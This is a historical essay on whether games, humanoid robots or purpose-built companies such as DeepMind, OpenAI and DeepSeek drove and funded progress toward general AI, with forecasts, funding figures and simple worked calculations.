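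Histories of behaviour trees give the games industry more credit. Colledanchise and Ögren (2017), in *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI*, write that the industry developed behaviour trees and academics followed. Iovino, Scukins and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI*, agree that game programmers had the idea first, but find it unclear which of them was first, because many shared their ideas in blog posts and talks. They name Isla as an important contributor, along with Michael Mateas and Andrew Stern, who made Façade. They also report a proof that a behaviour tree can do anything a subsumption architecture can. The proof shows that the two are similar, but not that behaviour trees developed from subsumption architectures.

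Isla had two degrees from MIT and may well have known Brooks's work, though he does not cite it in his 2005 account of Halo 2. Mateas ran a laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology. The line between the industry and the universities is therefore blurry, and Brooks's claim of influence is plausible but unproven. Either way, behaviour trees help people write down behaviour they have already thought of, which made general intelligence less necessary.

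### From graphics cards to AI chips

The industry's largest contribution came from its customers' demand for better graphics, a demand Laird had thought was nearly over. To draw a scene, a computer must work out the colour of every dot on the screen. A screen of 1,024 by 768 has 786,432 dots, so at 60 images a second the computer must calculate about 47 million colours every second. Most of these calculations are alike and do not depend on one another. The makers of graphics processing units (GPUs) therefore built chips that do many simple calculations at the same time, whereas an ordinary processor does a few complicated ones very quickly.

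A neural network needs the same kind of computation. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so each pass requires a million multiplications, which can all be done in parallel.

At first scientists could use graphics cards only by disguising their problems as pictures, with numbers stored as colours. Ian Buck and his colleagues at Stanford made this easier with a programming language called Brook, published in 2004. Buck then joined the chip maker Nvidia, which announced CUDA in 2006. CUDA let programmers write ordinary calculations for graphics cards without treating them as pictures. Nvidia built support for it into its gaming cards, so people who bought cards to play games also helped to pay for scientific computing features that most of them never used.

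In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, the Stanford researchers Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) trained a deep belief network, a type of layered neural network, up to 70 times faster on a graphics card than on a dual-core processor. Training a network with 100 million adjustable numbers took about a day instead of several weeks. For sparse coding, another method of finding patterns in unlabelled data, their program was 5 to 15 times faster than earlier ones.

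Such figures depend a lot on how well the program for the slower chip uses it. Lee and colleagues (2010) at Intel carefully tuned 14 kinds of calculation for both types of chip and found that an Nvidia gaming card was only about 2.5 times faster on average. Intel sold ordinary processors, so it had an interest in that result. But a researcher who used the ready-made tools for each chip could save weeks, and by 2012 two gaming cards were enough to train AlexNet.

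Nvidia's revenue from AI and other data-centre work first overtook its gaming revenue in the quarter that ended in July 2020, at $1.75 billion against $1.65 billion. Gaming regained the lead, then lost it again in the quarter to May 2022, when it brought in $3.62 billion against $3.75 billion from data centres. In the financial year that ended in January 2025, data centres brought in $115.2 billion and gaming $11.4 billion. Gamers had paid for the early development of Nvidia's chips, but by then they mattered little to what the company built next for AI.

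Laird and van Lent's fifth reason was therefore half right. Games did lead to cheap computing power for AI, but they expected the graphics card to take over work from the main processor, leaving it free to run the AI. Instead, AI moved onto the graphics chip, and most of it ran in data centres rather than on consoles.

### Learning to play

Laird and van Lent had a stronger case when they called games good places for research. They proposed building characters for games, and contrasted this with John McCarthy's idea of studying how a program could play one. The best-known successes of the 2010s were programs that played games, as in McCarthy's idea.

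In 2013 Marc Bellemare and his colleagues, most of them at the University of Alberta, published the Arcade Learning Environment, which let a program play old Atari 2600 games. These games have a score, which can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, and a computer can play them much faster than a person. They also vary enough that a method that works on many of them is unlikely to rely on a trick. DeepMind, a general-AI company whose co-founder Demis Hassabis had designed games, used the Atari games to develop a program called DQN.

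Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2015), in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, explain how it works. DQN receives the last four images on the screen and the score. A neural network turns the images into one number for each possible joystick action, which estimates the total future reward if the program takes that action now. Usually the program takes the action with the highest estimate, and sometimes it tries a random one in case it finds something better. It then compares its estimate with this target:

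target = reward + discount × highest estimate for the next situation

This applies the temporal-difference idea from Sutton's work to actions. Suppose DQN estimated 2.0 for moving left, then received a reward of 1 and estimated 1.5 for its best next action. With a discount of 0.99, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 1.5 = 2.485. The first estimate was 0.485 too low, and backpropagation adjusts the weights to reduce the error.

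Earlier attempts to combine neural networks with this kind of learning had often been unstable, for two main reasons. Successive images are nearly identical, so the network learns too much from whatever is happening now. DeepMind dealt with this by storing up to a million past moments and training on random samples from them. Each change to the network also changes the targets it is trained to match, so DeepMind calculated the targets with an older copy of the network and updated that copy only occasionally.

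DQN applied one general learning method, with the same design and settings, to 49 games. It beat the best earlier reinforcement-learning methods on 43 of them, and on 29 it reached at least 75 percent of a professional games tester's score. But DeepMind trained a separate network from scratch for each game, so each network learned to play only one. Each was trained on about 38 days' worth of play, while the tester had practised for about two hours. In Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must do many things correctly before scoring at all, DQN scored zero.

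The games then became much harder. StarCraft II hides most of the map, offers an enormous number of possible actions and lasts for thousands of steps. Its publisher, Blizzard, worked with DeepMind on an interface and released recordings of matches. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes the resulting program, AlphaStar, which first learned to imitate people from the recordings and then improved by playing against other versions of itself. A program that plays only its latest version can keep cycling through the same strategies, because strategy A may beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. DeepMind therefore kept a league of past and present players, including some trained only to find weaknesses in the others. AlphaStar was eventually rated above 99.8 percent of ranked human players.

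OpenAI chose Dota 2, in which two teams of five fight for control of a map. Its system, OpenAI Five, trained for ten months by playing against itself, which OpenAI put at about 45,000 years of play. In April 2019 it beat the world champions, OG, by two games to none. It also won 99.4 percent of more than 7,000 games against members of the public. These matches used only 17 of the game's more than 100 playable heroes, and OpenAI Five and AlphaStar could each play only one game.

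Game-playing projects such as OpenAI Five mainly contributed experience with reinforcement learning on a very large scale to later AI systems. OpenAI Five was trained with proximal policy optimisation, a method that limits how far each update can change the program's behaviour. OpenAI introduced the method in 2017 and tested it on Atari games and simulated robots. In 2022 the company used it to train language models on human judgements of their answers. General-AI companies therefore developed a part of modern AI training partly on games, while the game studios mostly supplied the games.

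### Generated worlds and game-trained agents

Researchers have since also used games as a source of data about how things move and what happens when somebody acts. Bruce, Dennis and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind trained *Genie* on 30,000 hours of internet videos of two-dimensional platform games. The videos did not record which buttons the players had pressed, so one part of the model labelled the change between successive images with one of only eight codes. Another part predicted the next image from the earlier images and the code. Because the player's choices are much of what makes the next image hard to predict, the codes came to stand for actions such as moving left or jumping. A person could then choose the codes and play in a world that the model generated image by image.

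Genie 3, which Google DeepMind announced in August 2025, generates a place from a written description and lets the user move around in it for a few minutes at 24 frames a second. Things that go out of view can stay consistent for about a minute. Google DeepMind regards such world models as a step towards AGI because they could give agents an unlimited supply of places to practise. Laird and van Lent made the same argument for the cheap, rich worlds of computer games, but Genie 3 can generate a world without a game studio.

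Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, presented in November 2025, is an agent that practises in such worlds. It sees only the screen, uses a virtual keyboard and mouse, and follows instructions in commercial games. The first SIMA, from 2024, was trained with the cooperation of eight studios and could follow short commands. SIMA 2 is built around Google's Gemini model, so it can work out the steps towards a larger goal and discuss them with the player. The company reported that SIMA 2 completed about twice as many tasks as the first version and could improve through its own practice, including in worlds made by Genie 3. It still struggled with long tasks and had a short memory. Much of its generality comes from Gemini, which did not learn language by playing games.

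General Intuition, a start-up, comes closer to what the games enthusiasts expected, because its main asset came from players. It grew out of Medal, a service for sharing video game clips, to which players upload about two billion a year. Players tend to upload their best and worst moments, so the clips contain many unusual situations. In October 2025 General Intuition raised about $134 million to train agents that understand movement through space, for use in games and later in machines such as rescue drones. It is still uncertain how well skills learned from the clips will carry over to the physical world.

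John Carmack is the most prominent person to leave the games industry to build general AI. He was the lead programmer of Quake, and Laird's bot played Quake II through an interface that Carmack's studio had published. In 2022 he founded Keen Technologies with $20 million from investors, and Richard Sutton began working with him the next year. In May 2025 Carmack showed a robot that plays an Atari game using a camera and a real joystick. An ordinary simulator pauses until the program chooses its next move, but a real console keeps running. Carmack reported that delays people hardly notice can badly hurt methods that do well in simulation. He also stressed that programs still struggle to learn several games in a row without forgetting the earlier ones. These experiments are useful tests of known weaknesses, but they are a long way from a general AI system.

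Studios have begun to buy the talking characters that Laird and van Lent wanted. In May 2025 Epic Games added a Darth Vader to Fortnite that could hold a spoken conversation, using Google's Gemini for the words and a model from ElevenLabs for the voice. Game characters did acquire some general intelligence, but it came from companies outside the games industry.

### What became of the forecast

Laird and van Lent claimed that games would soon need human-level AI and that games would be a good place to develop it. The first claim was wrong for at least two decades, because players were content with a convincing appearance of intelligence and studios had no reason to pay for more. The second was largely right. Researchers learned a great deal from Atari, StarCraft and Dota, and they still test general models in small game-like worlds, as in ARC-AGI-3.

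The effect of gaming chips on AI is harder to judge. Without tens of millions of players there would probably have been no cheap GPUs, and without cheap GPUs there would probably have been no AlexNet as early as 2012. Specialised hardware would likely have come anyway, since Google began using AI chips of its own design in 2015, but Google had reason to build them because neural networks trained on graphics cards had already produced strong results. The games industry may well have brought strong AI forward by several years.

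This still does not vindicate the forecast. Laird and van Lent expected demand for better characters to drive progress in AI, but demand for better graphics drove it instead. The games industry deserves credit for hardware and for worlds to experiment in, and some credit for behaviour trees. It did not make the first general AI systems, and even the talking characters in its games now depend on companies that set out to build general AI.

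## The case for humanoid robotics

Hans Moravec, like Laird and van Lent, wanted customers to pay for human-level AI one improvement at a time, in his case by buying useful robots. In *Rise of the Robots* (1999), he predicted that by 2040 a freely moving machine would have the intellectual abilities of a person, and he described how the market would lead to such a machine.

He planned to start with a "navigation head", a basketball-sized unit with cameras and mapping software that could be fitted to the driverless carts, floor cleaners and forklift trucks that factories already used. Income and experience from these would lead to a $1,000 robot vacuum cleaner. If that sold well, competitors and investors would follow, and manufacturers would add arms for dusting and picking things up. By about 2010 somebody would be selling a person-sized "universal robot" that could do almost any simple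 chore. Whenever a robot was too clumsy or too stupid for a job customers wanted done, its makers would have a reason to improve it.

Moravec (2003) recalls in *Robots, After All* that small American companies in the 1980s sold robots that often cost more than $50,000 and needed expert installation. No company sold more than a few dozen in a decade. Customers also rejected robots that worked perfectly for a month and then got stuck in a corner or rolled over somebody's foot. He concluded that a robot had to be affordable, simple enough for buyers to set up themselves, and able to run for six months without a serious mistake.

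He expected four generations of universal robot, each with the brainpower of a more advanced animal. He measured brainpower in MIPS, or millions of computer instructions per second.

| Comparable animal | What the robot could do | Forecast of 1999 | Forecast of October 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard | Chores that programmers had spelled out in advance | 5,000 MIPS by 2010 | 10,000 MIPS by 2020 |
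| Mouse | Learn from reward and punishment | 100,000 MIPS | 300,000 MIPS by about 2033 |
| Monkey | Rehearse its actions in a simulated world | 5 million MIPS | 10 million MIPS by about 2043 |
| Human | Reason abstractly | 100 million MIPS by 2040 to 2050 | 300 million MIPS by about 2053 |

The first generation slipped by ten years between the two forecasts. The last generation slipped by three years counting from 2050, or by 13 counting from 2040.

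Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, took animals as his guide because evolution reached human intelligence in small steps, each of which was an animal that could survive. He argued that engineers could likewise get there through a series of products that could sell, and would need "no great theories or insights". He also used evolution to estimate how long this would take. Animals took about 200 million years to get from the first nervous systems to a brain like a guppy's, and robots had covered similar ground in about 20 years. At that speed, robots would cover the remaining 350 million years of evolution in 35 years.

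This assumes that the longer something took to evolve, the harder it is to engineer. Our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size in the last three million years, which on Moravec's scale would take robots less than four months.

### The computing power arrived early

Moravec's best evidence that computing power mattered was the recent history of robots. For decades most AI researchers had computers of about 1 MIPS, because they used progress in electronics to get cheaper machines instead of faster ones. In 1980 a robot called the Stanford Cart took five hours to cross 30 metres of obstacles. By 2000 his laboratory's program, running at 1,000 MIPS, could build a detailed three-dimensional map fast enough for a robot moving at a slow walk.

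He based his figure for human intelligence on the retina, the layer at the back of the eye, which does some image processing before the signal reaches the brain. It checks about a million small regions for edges or movement, ten times a second. From his work on robot vision, he knew that an efficient program needs at least 100 instructions for each check:

1,000,000 regions × 10 checks a second × 100 instructions = 1,000 MIPS

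The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as this part of the retina. If the brain does as much work per gram as the retina, a computer would need 75 million MIPS to match it. Moravec rounded this up to 100 million MIPS, which is 100 trillion instructions a second.

He called this "a risky extrapolation", but even a large error would not change the date much. If computing power for a given price doubles every year, the forecast would be 19 months too early if matching a brain takes three times as much computing power as he thought, and ten years too early if it takes a thousand times as much.

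Cheap hardware reached Moravec's figure well ahead of schedule. In 1999 he mentioned a $1,600 laptop that ran at a little over 500 MIPS. Nvidia released a $699 gaming card with a peak speed of about 30 trillion calculations a second in September 2020, and a $1,999 card with a peak of about 105 trillion in January 2025. The later card's peak is about 200,000 times the laptop's speed, which means speed doubled about every 17 months. The comparison is rough, because a calculation on a graphics card is not the same as an instruction on a laptop, and the cards reach their peak only when they can do many calculations in parallel. But Moravec based his estimate on image processing, which suits graphics cards.

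By 2020, a robot maker could buy roughly three times the computing power that Moravec had estimated for a monkey. He had expected even the lizard generation of robots to do almost any simple chore, but no robot on sale could. This shows that computing power was not enough without the right programs, though it doesn't show that brains have an ability that computers lack. His estimate also covers only the power needed to run a mind, not the much larger amount needed to train one. Moravec was counting on the market to produce the programs, so his forecast depended on robots selling.

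### Cog and the Atom Project

Rodney Brooks wanted to build a humanoid robot for a scientific reason. In *Building Brains for Bodies*, Brooks and Stein (1993) proposed a robot at MIT, later named Cog, that would learn to think by building on its bodily experiences. They criticised the usual approach to AI as an attempt to build a "brain-in-a-box", a symbol-manipulating program that somebody can later connect to a camera and an arm. In their view, this approach could not explain how a symbol such as "dolphin" comes to refer to anything in the world.

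Brooks and Stein described a brain-damaged patient who could look at a picture of a dolphin and talk about its habitat and its role in the US military. When someone asked him aloud what a dolphin was, he thought it was "either a fish or a bird." They inferred that the brain stores knowledge partly according to the sense it came through. They also drew on the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson, who argue that people understand abstract ideas through bodily ones, as when we "confront" a fact. Cog therefore needed a humanlike torso that could lose its balance, with strain gauges to register its posture and heat sensors to register how hard its motors had worked. The patient's case is good evidence about how human brains are organised, but it doesn't show that every intelligent system must be organised the same way.

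ARPA supported the laboratory's AI research, and the Japanese electronics company Matsushita also contributed. The first version of Cog had no arms, could not hear and saw only in black and white, because the group could not yet afford more.

Five years later, *Alternative Essences of Intelligence* (Brooks, Breazeal and colleagues, 1998) reported that Cog could point at things it saw and turn a crank. A separate robot head could find a person's face and copy a nod. Each joint in Cog's arms had its own rhythm generator, and no program coordinated the two arms. When Cog held one end of a slinky, a loose toy spring, in each hand, the pull of the spring synchronized the arms. The team argued that a real body makes the programmer's job easier, because the physical world already provides gravity and friction. Laird had drawn the opposite conclusion and used games to avoid the trouble of real sensors.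 Marvin Minsky thought the group should have built Cog as a simulation.

Cog's skills were at best those of a young infant, and nobody showed that they would grow into reasoning. Work on it had stopped by 2003. Brooks had never promised quick results. He told reporters that his ultimate goal was to build Commander Data, the android in Star Trek, but according to MIT News' *Team building humanoid robot*, he admitted that this probably wouldn't happen in his lifetime.

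Mitsuo Kawato, a neuroscientist at the ATR research institute in Kyoto, was more ambitious. In 2003 he called on the Japanese government to spend 50 billion yen ($446 million) a year for thirty years on a robot with the mental, physical and emotional abilities of a five-year-old, according to Capps (2004) in *The Humanoid Race*. He named the plan the Atom Project after the robot boy in Osamu Tezuka's comics, known in English as Astro Boy. Like Brooks, he believed a humanlike mind needs a body. "The mechanical brain must have a mechanical body," he says in Time's *Mitsuo Kawato*.

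Kawato's team had already built a humanoid called DB in a five-year state programme that began in 1996. Kawato lists 24 things it could do before it was three years old, including juggling, air hockey and an Okinawan folk dance. It learned most of them by watching people or through methods based on theories of how the brain works. He also conceded that no robot or computer could yet understand a conversation or a scene as well as a child of two or three. In the same text, he set a goal of building a robot with the abilities of a five-year-old in ten years rather than thirty.

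Kawato compared the project to Apollo, which gave a discouraged country a goal that anyone could understand. But engineers in 1961 knew the physics of getting to the moon, whereas nobody in 2003 knew how to build a five-year-old's mind. Kawato also expected valuable spin-offs and mentioned Teflon pans as one of Apollo's, although shops had sold them before Apollo began.

A year after Kawato's request, the Atom Project was still only a proposal. According to MIT Technology Review, the Japanese government was spending $28 million a year on robot development in the early 2000s, about a sixteenth of what Kawato wanted. eWeek's *Japan Wants 10 Million AI Robots Operating by 2040* reports that the industry ministry has since commissioned a 380-billion-yen project on AI for robots, more than seven times Kawato's annual figure without adjusting for inflation.

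Humanoid robotics was never purely commercial. Cog was a university project, and Kawato wanted taxpayers to fund most of Atom, with help from academics and companies. Even Moravec, who put so much faith in the market, developed his mapping program at a university. The Defense Department had paid for that work since 1999, and his earlier funders included the Navy, NASA and a few companies.

### ASIMO and QRIO

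Honda and Sony spent their own money on humanoid robots. In the 1990s Honda built P-2, a robot that could climb stairs and hand flowers to children. According to MIT Technology Review, videos of P-2 caused such a stir in Japan that the government started a five-year humanoid programme, with about $8 million in its first year.

In 2000 Honda introduced ASIMO, a robot 120 centimetres tall that could walk smoothly, climb stairs and shake hands. In the encyclopaedia article *robotics*, Moravec (2003) estimates that Honda spent about $100 million developing this line of robots and about $1 million building each one. Honda rented them out for $20,000 a day. They could do no useful work, and their batteries ran down after half an hour of walking or even standing. Jeffrey Smith, who led the ASIMO project in North America, described the project to TMS, a society of materials engineers, as an exercise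 in mobility research.

ASIMO balanced and adjusted its steps itself as it walked, but staff had prepared most of the speech and gestures in its shows. When it worked as a guide at a Tokyo museum in 2013, it could not distinguish visitors raising a hand to ask a question from visitors holding up a phone to take a picture. Visitors had to choose their questions from a list of about a hundred on a touch screen.

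Sony's QRIO was 23 inches tall and could sing, dance and get up after a fall. The Christian Science Monitor reported that it could run 15 yards a minute, or about half a mile an hour. Sony claimed that it was the first robot to run. The company did not plan to sell it.

In 1999 Sony released AIBO, a $2,500 robot dog that chased coloured balls and recognised its owner. The first 5,000 sold out immediately, and by 2003 Sony had sold several hundred thousand. AIBO was probably the closest product to the robot toy that the Slashdot commenter had in mind. Moravec noted that a toy can entertain people without doing anything reliably. This made toys easier to sell than working robots, but it gave Sony little reason to make AIBO much more intelligent, just as game studios had little reason to improve their characters.

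Managers at both companies made Moravec's argument. They expected later models to do useful work, and thought early experience would give them an advantage once robots became a huge market. That market did not come soon enough. In January 2006 Sony, which was cutting costs under a new chief executive, stopped making AIBO and developing QRIO. Honda released its last model of ASIMO in 2011, according to Science Japan. In 2018 the Japanese press reported that Honda had ended development to concentrate on more practical machines, and ASIMO gave its last regular museum show in 2022. Both humanoids were projects of corporate research laboratories, funded by the companies' car and electronics businesses, and they ended when the parent companies decided to spend the money elsewhere.

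### Customers bought the Roomba

Moravec himself expected wheeled robots to have an economic advantage over humanoids, and they did. Walking requires machinery tens of times more complex than wheels, so it costs more, wears out faster and uses more power. In April 2003, when helpers for the elderly such as the humanoid Wakamaru were still prototypes, Web Japan's *Domestic Robots No Longer Confined to Science Fiction* (2003) noted that a robot vacuum cleaner was already on sale.

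iRobot, a company Brooks co-founded, made the Roomba, a $200 vacuum cleaner shaped like a large frisbee. It worked along the lines of his subsumption architecture and had no map or plan. The original Roomba spiralled outwards over open floor, bounced along walls, backed away from stairs and wriggled free when it got stuck. Moravec thought it had "a fraction of the wits of a beetle".

A little arithmetic shows why this was enough. Suppose a robot wanders at random until it has swept an area equal to k times the floor. On average it misses a share e^(−k) of the floor, so it cleans

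share cleaned = 1 − e^(−k)

With k = 1 it cleans 63 percent of the floor, and with k = 3 it cleans 95 percent. Real rooms don't match this formula exactly, but a robot that can't track its position can clean nearly the whole floor by travelling about three times as far as a perfect one. The extra travel uses a little more electricity, and few owners mind if a vacuum cleaner takes an hour.

The value of housework also limits how much a smarter robot is worth. If a family vacuums for an hour a week and values that hour at $10, a robot can save it at most $520 a year. A $200 Roomba is worth buying at that rate, but a $20,000 robot would have to do many other chores as well. Moravec used the same reasoning to explain why nobody ran mobile robots on supercomputers, which cost at least $500 an hour when the human driver they would replace cost perhaps $10.

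Those other chores are much harder to do well enough. A vacuum cleaner that misses a spot will probably get it next time, but a robot that drops a glass has broken it. Suppose a robot with arms handles 50 objects a day. To meet Moravec's standard of six months without a serious mistake, it must handle about 9,000 objects in a row without dropping any. A robot that succeeds 99 percent of the time drops something every other day. Getting from 99 percent to better than 99.99 percent takes years of work, and few customers would buy the versions in between. Gamers, by contrast, would pay for each slightly faster graphics card, so graphics chips made the steady commercial progress that Moravec wanted for robots.

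The mass market for robot vacuum cleaners arrived, and much of his description of them came true. In 2015 iRobot released a Roomba that mapped the home with a camera, and in 2018 one that emptied its own dust into its dock, as he had imagined in 1999. By 2020 the company had sold more than 30 million home robots. But the vacuum cleaners did not lead to robots with arms that dusted and tidied. In 2019 iRobot had revenue of about $1.2 billion and spent about $140 million on research and development, less than a third of what Kawato had asked for each year. Most of that research spending went on better home robots.

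### Paying for strong AI and needing a body

Moravec's claim that robot sales would pay for strong AI is separate from Brooks and Kawato's claim that a humanlike mind needs a body. Robot sales could have paid for an AI that turned out not to need a body. A body could also be essential even if robot sales never raise enough money, in which case a government or a rich company would have to pay for the research.

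Judging by the record up to about 2020, Moravec was wrong about who would pay for the development of AI. He could fairly reply that his date for human-level robots is still decades away. But he expected sales to drive progress from the start, and when cheap robots finally sold in their millions, the sales led to better vacuum cleaners rather than more general robots. The newer humanoid companies do little to support his argument, since many of them build on general AI models that other companies had already developed.

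The test of Brooks and Kawato's claim has to be what systems without bodies can learn. Sales figures can't settle it, and neither can their own projects, because Cog was small and made only a start on its goals, and the Atom Project never began.

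## The case for companies founded to build general AI

Laird, van Lent and Moravec all expected human-level AI to grow out of products that people bought for other reasons. Another possibility was that it would take a well-funded company founded solely to build it. Few people took this position in the argument of 2000, although one such company, Webmind, already existed. It had a team of 45 people researching general AI between 1998 and 2001, and it closed without building it.

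By 2009 a company at least seemed a plausible source of the first AGI. That year AGI researchers, eleven of them academics, took the survey described in AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*. They estimated how likely a very bad outcome would be if the first AGI came from an open-source project, the US military or a for-profit software company. The survey did not include a university as an option.

### By accident or on purpose

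People who expected general AI as a by-product could point to many businesses with a reason to build it. A better version of Siri, Apple's voice assistant, has to understand whatever its owner says. A program that writes advertisements has to learn what interests people. Share-trading firms have perhaps the best reason to make their programs general, because a program earns more if it can assess whether a company's plans are realistic, in nanotechnology or any other industry. Firms could build general AI without believing in it, by making each version a little better than the last until one program turns out to be good at nearly everything.

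One objection to the by-product view is that anyone who knew enough to make a general AI by accident would also know enough to make one on purpose. But this doesn't explain where the knowledge comes from. If that knowledge built up over years of commercial work, firms would have been making money from it long before anyone could tell that it was enough for general AI. The by-product view would then be wrong only about the last step.

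Costs give a better reason to expect a deliberate effort. Say that a program for one job costs 5 to build, and a general program that can do any job costs 300. A firm with one job to do builds the narrow program, like Laird and van Lent's bank. A firm with ten jobs builds ten narrow programs for 50. The general program is cheaper only if

number of jobs × cost of a narrow program > cost of the general program

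which here means more than 60 jobs. A game studio or a maker of vacuum cleaners could therefore make sensible decisions for decades without ever building a general system. A company that wants to serve every market from the start would build one. This sum leaves out risk, though. The narrow programs will probably work, while nobody in 2010 could say whether a general one would, so its builders needed some motive besides the expected profit.

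They also needed backers, who were hard to find. In 2010 a researcher who had worked at Webmind estimated that 33 people could build a program with a toddler's abilities in about five years for $25 million. He had been refining his design since about 1996, but he had money for only a handful of people. He complained that when rich people asked the AI expert at their local university, the expert was likely to say that human-level AI was centuries away. He thought only a spectacular demonstration would change their minds, but he needed their money to build one.

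### DeepMind

In the same year Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London. Hassabis had worked in the games industry in the 1990s and then taken a doctorate in neuroscience. According to McDowell (2026), he showed that patients with damage to the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, had lost the ability to imagine rich new scenes as well as to recall the past. Legg had left academia to start the company. In *From academia to industry*, Legg (2014) says the founders wanted to combine machine learning with neuroscience "to create artificial agents with general intelligence".

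A year earlier, Legg had favoured an organisation that would act like an investment company, backing several promising teams and dropping those that made no progress. Once one team got close, everyone would concentrate on making its design safe. Legg thought that betting on a single approach meant almost certain failure, and Arrow gave much the same reason for trying many approaches early on. DeepMind instead gathered people with different approaches into one company, including specialists in neuroscience, deep learning, reinforcement learning and statistics.

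Hassabis chose to start a company, but not because he thought universities were incapable of the work. He told McDowell's audience at Stanford that if DeepMind had failed, he would have carried on "in academia or wherever." When an interviewer for Nobel Prize's *Demis Hassabis* (2024) asked whether it mattered that Google DeepMind was not a university, he said that good science can happen anywhere. He added that his field needed a lot of computers, which cost a lot of money, "so why not tap into private sector". He had modelled DeepMind on Bell Laboratories.

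The private sector was not keen at first. Hassabis recalls taking British venture capitalists a business plan with two steps, "solve intelligence" and "use it to solve everything else", and says they were "quite confused". According to DeepMind's *The Podcast* (2019), his love of chess helped him get start-up funding. The early investors included Peter Thiel and Elon Musk, who had both made fortunes in technology and could afford to lose their investment. The company began with a couple of million dollars, and the founders took no salary. The money was running out, and their program still could not win a point at Pong, the simplest of the Atari games. When it began to win, DeepMind had the kind of demonstration that the researcher from Webmind had lacked.

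Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for about $500 million. Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator's dilemma* (2026) reports that Hassabis turned down a higher offer from Facebook (now Meta). He says that he and his colleagues wanted to be the first to build AGI and that Google's "enormous compute power" would get them there sooner, though he knew they were in some ways selling too cheaply.

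Hassabis tells this story as a Nobel laureate and a senior figure at Google, which bought his company, so his motives may look tidier in hindsight. But the sale shows how short of resources a general-AI company was. DeepMind had been independent for only about four years when Google bought it, and Google's advertising business paid for it from then on. Advertising helped to produce general AI by funding a laboratory with a different aim, without any program for choosing advertisements having to become intelligent.

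### OpenAI

The sale alarmed Musk, who feared that Google would monopolize advanced AI. In 2015 he joined Sam Altman and others in founding OpenAI as a non-profit whose research was to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return." Its founders thought then that progress depended mainly on top researchers' ideas and less on very large computers. If they had been right, a lab funded by donations or a good university department might have been enough.

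OpenAI (2024) reports that it received $137 million in cash donations, less than a third of it from Musk. Amazon, Microsoft and Google also gave it computing credits and discounts worth at least $100 million in total. By 2019 OpenAI's leaders had concluded that the best systems would keep needing more computing power. They estimated that building AGI would cost about $10 billion, more than 70 times the cash they had received. The researcher from Webmind had asked for $25 million, one four-hundredth of that amount, to build a toddler-level AI.

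In March 2019 they set up a company under the non-profit's control. It could sell stakes to investors and offer them to employees, but OpenAI (2019) limited the first investors' returns to 100 times what they put in. An investor who put in $10 million could get back at most $1 billion. If the stake earned $3 billion, the other $2 billion would go to the non-profit. Leaving aside interest and smaller payouts, the offer made sense for anyone who thought that

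chance of reaching the cap × 100 > 1

which means a chance above 1 percent. This arrangement suited people who thought that general AI was unlikely but would be enormously valuable. It also let OpenAI compete for researchers by offering them shares, which a charity cannot do.

The company first raised over $100 million, and Microsoft then put in $1 billion. Vanian (2019), in *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised*, called Microsoft's money "merely petty cash" compared with what OpenAI would need. By the end of 2024 OpenAI had confirmed this, saying that it had to raise more than it had imagined and that investors putting in that much wanted ordinary shares. In October 2025 it turned the company into a public benefit corporation, which must by law consider its mission and other people's interests as well as its shareholders'. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*,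 the non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation.

OpenAI published its account of the donations while arguing for this change, so it had a reason to stress how little a charity could raise. Still, its figures support the basic point. Donors gave OpenAI far more than CIFAR had spent on neural networks in ten years, but the money was nowhere near enough for what the company wanted to do.

### DeepSeek

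DeepSeek came from High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that uses computer models to choose its trades. Few people would have named such a business as a likely source of general AI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, studied AI at Zhejiang University and made his money with the fund. In April 2023 High-Flyer announced that it would "explore the essence of AGI", and it created DeepSeek a month later, according to Fortune (2025). The fund reportedly still managed $8 billion in assets.

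DeepSeek's language models did not develop from a trading program, which is how some people had expected a general mind to arise. Liang said the models had no direct connection with finance. High-Flyer gave DeepSeek money, some of its first staff and, above all, chips. The fund owned about a hundred graphics cards in 2015 and a thousand in 2019. *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek, the Chinese AI startup* (Ma, 2025) reports that Liang began buying thousands of Nvidia chips in 2021. That year the fund spent 1 billion yuan on a computer with about 10,000 of them, well before ChatGPT made such chips scarce. By 2023 no more than five companies in China had that many.

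The journalist Yu Lili (于丽丽), in *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), asked Liang why a fund would want so many cards. He answered that a few would have been enough for trading and that he was mainly curious about how far AI could go. He compared the purchase to buying a piano for a family that can afford one and has people eager to play. Asked about profit, he said, "If we have to find a commercial reason, we probably can't". He had approached venture capitalists but found that they wanted products quickly and a way to sell their stakes.

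Liang may not have been motivated by curiosity alone. Fortune reports that regulators had cracked down on funds like High-Flyer, which had lost money, and that it was under further pressure when it turned to AI. Moving into a field the Chinese government favoured was politically useful as well as interesting to him. We can't tell from Liang's own account how much each motive mattered, but neither gave him a reason to wait for a customer who needed general AI.

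In a second interview, from July 2024, Liang said that DeepSeek would put research before applications and had no plans to raise money soon. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, which translates the interview, says that the company had just set off a price war in China by charging very little to use its V2 model. Liang claimed that DeepSeek still made a small profit at this price. He said that the obstacle for the company was the American ban on selling advanced chips to China.

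Liang also argued that large firms have no clear advantage, because their existing businesses fund them but also burden them. Arrow had made a similar point about monopolists, who gain less from an invention that replaces something they already sell. Liang's argument is better at explaining why big firms were slow to start than why they would lose. OpenAI's chatbot threatened Google's search business, but Google had enough researchers, chips and money to catch up.

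### The products came afterwards

When OpenAI set up its company in 2019, it said it was working on "new AI technologies, not commercial products" and hoped to work out how to earn a return only after it had built safe AGI. But by 2020 it needed to show investors that its technology could earn money sooner, so it built its first product, which gave other companies access to its language models. ChatGPT followed in 2022, and by the end of 2024 more than 300 million people used it every week, most of them for free.

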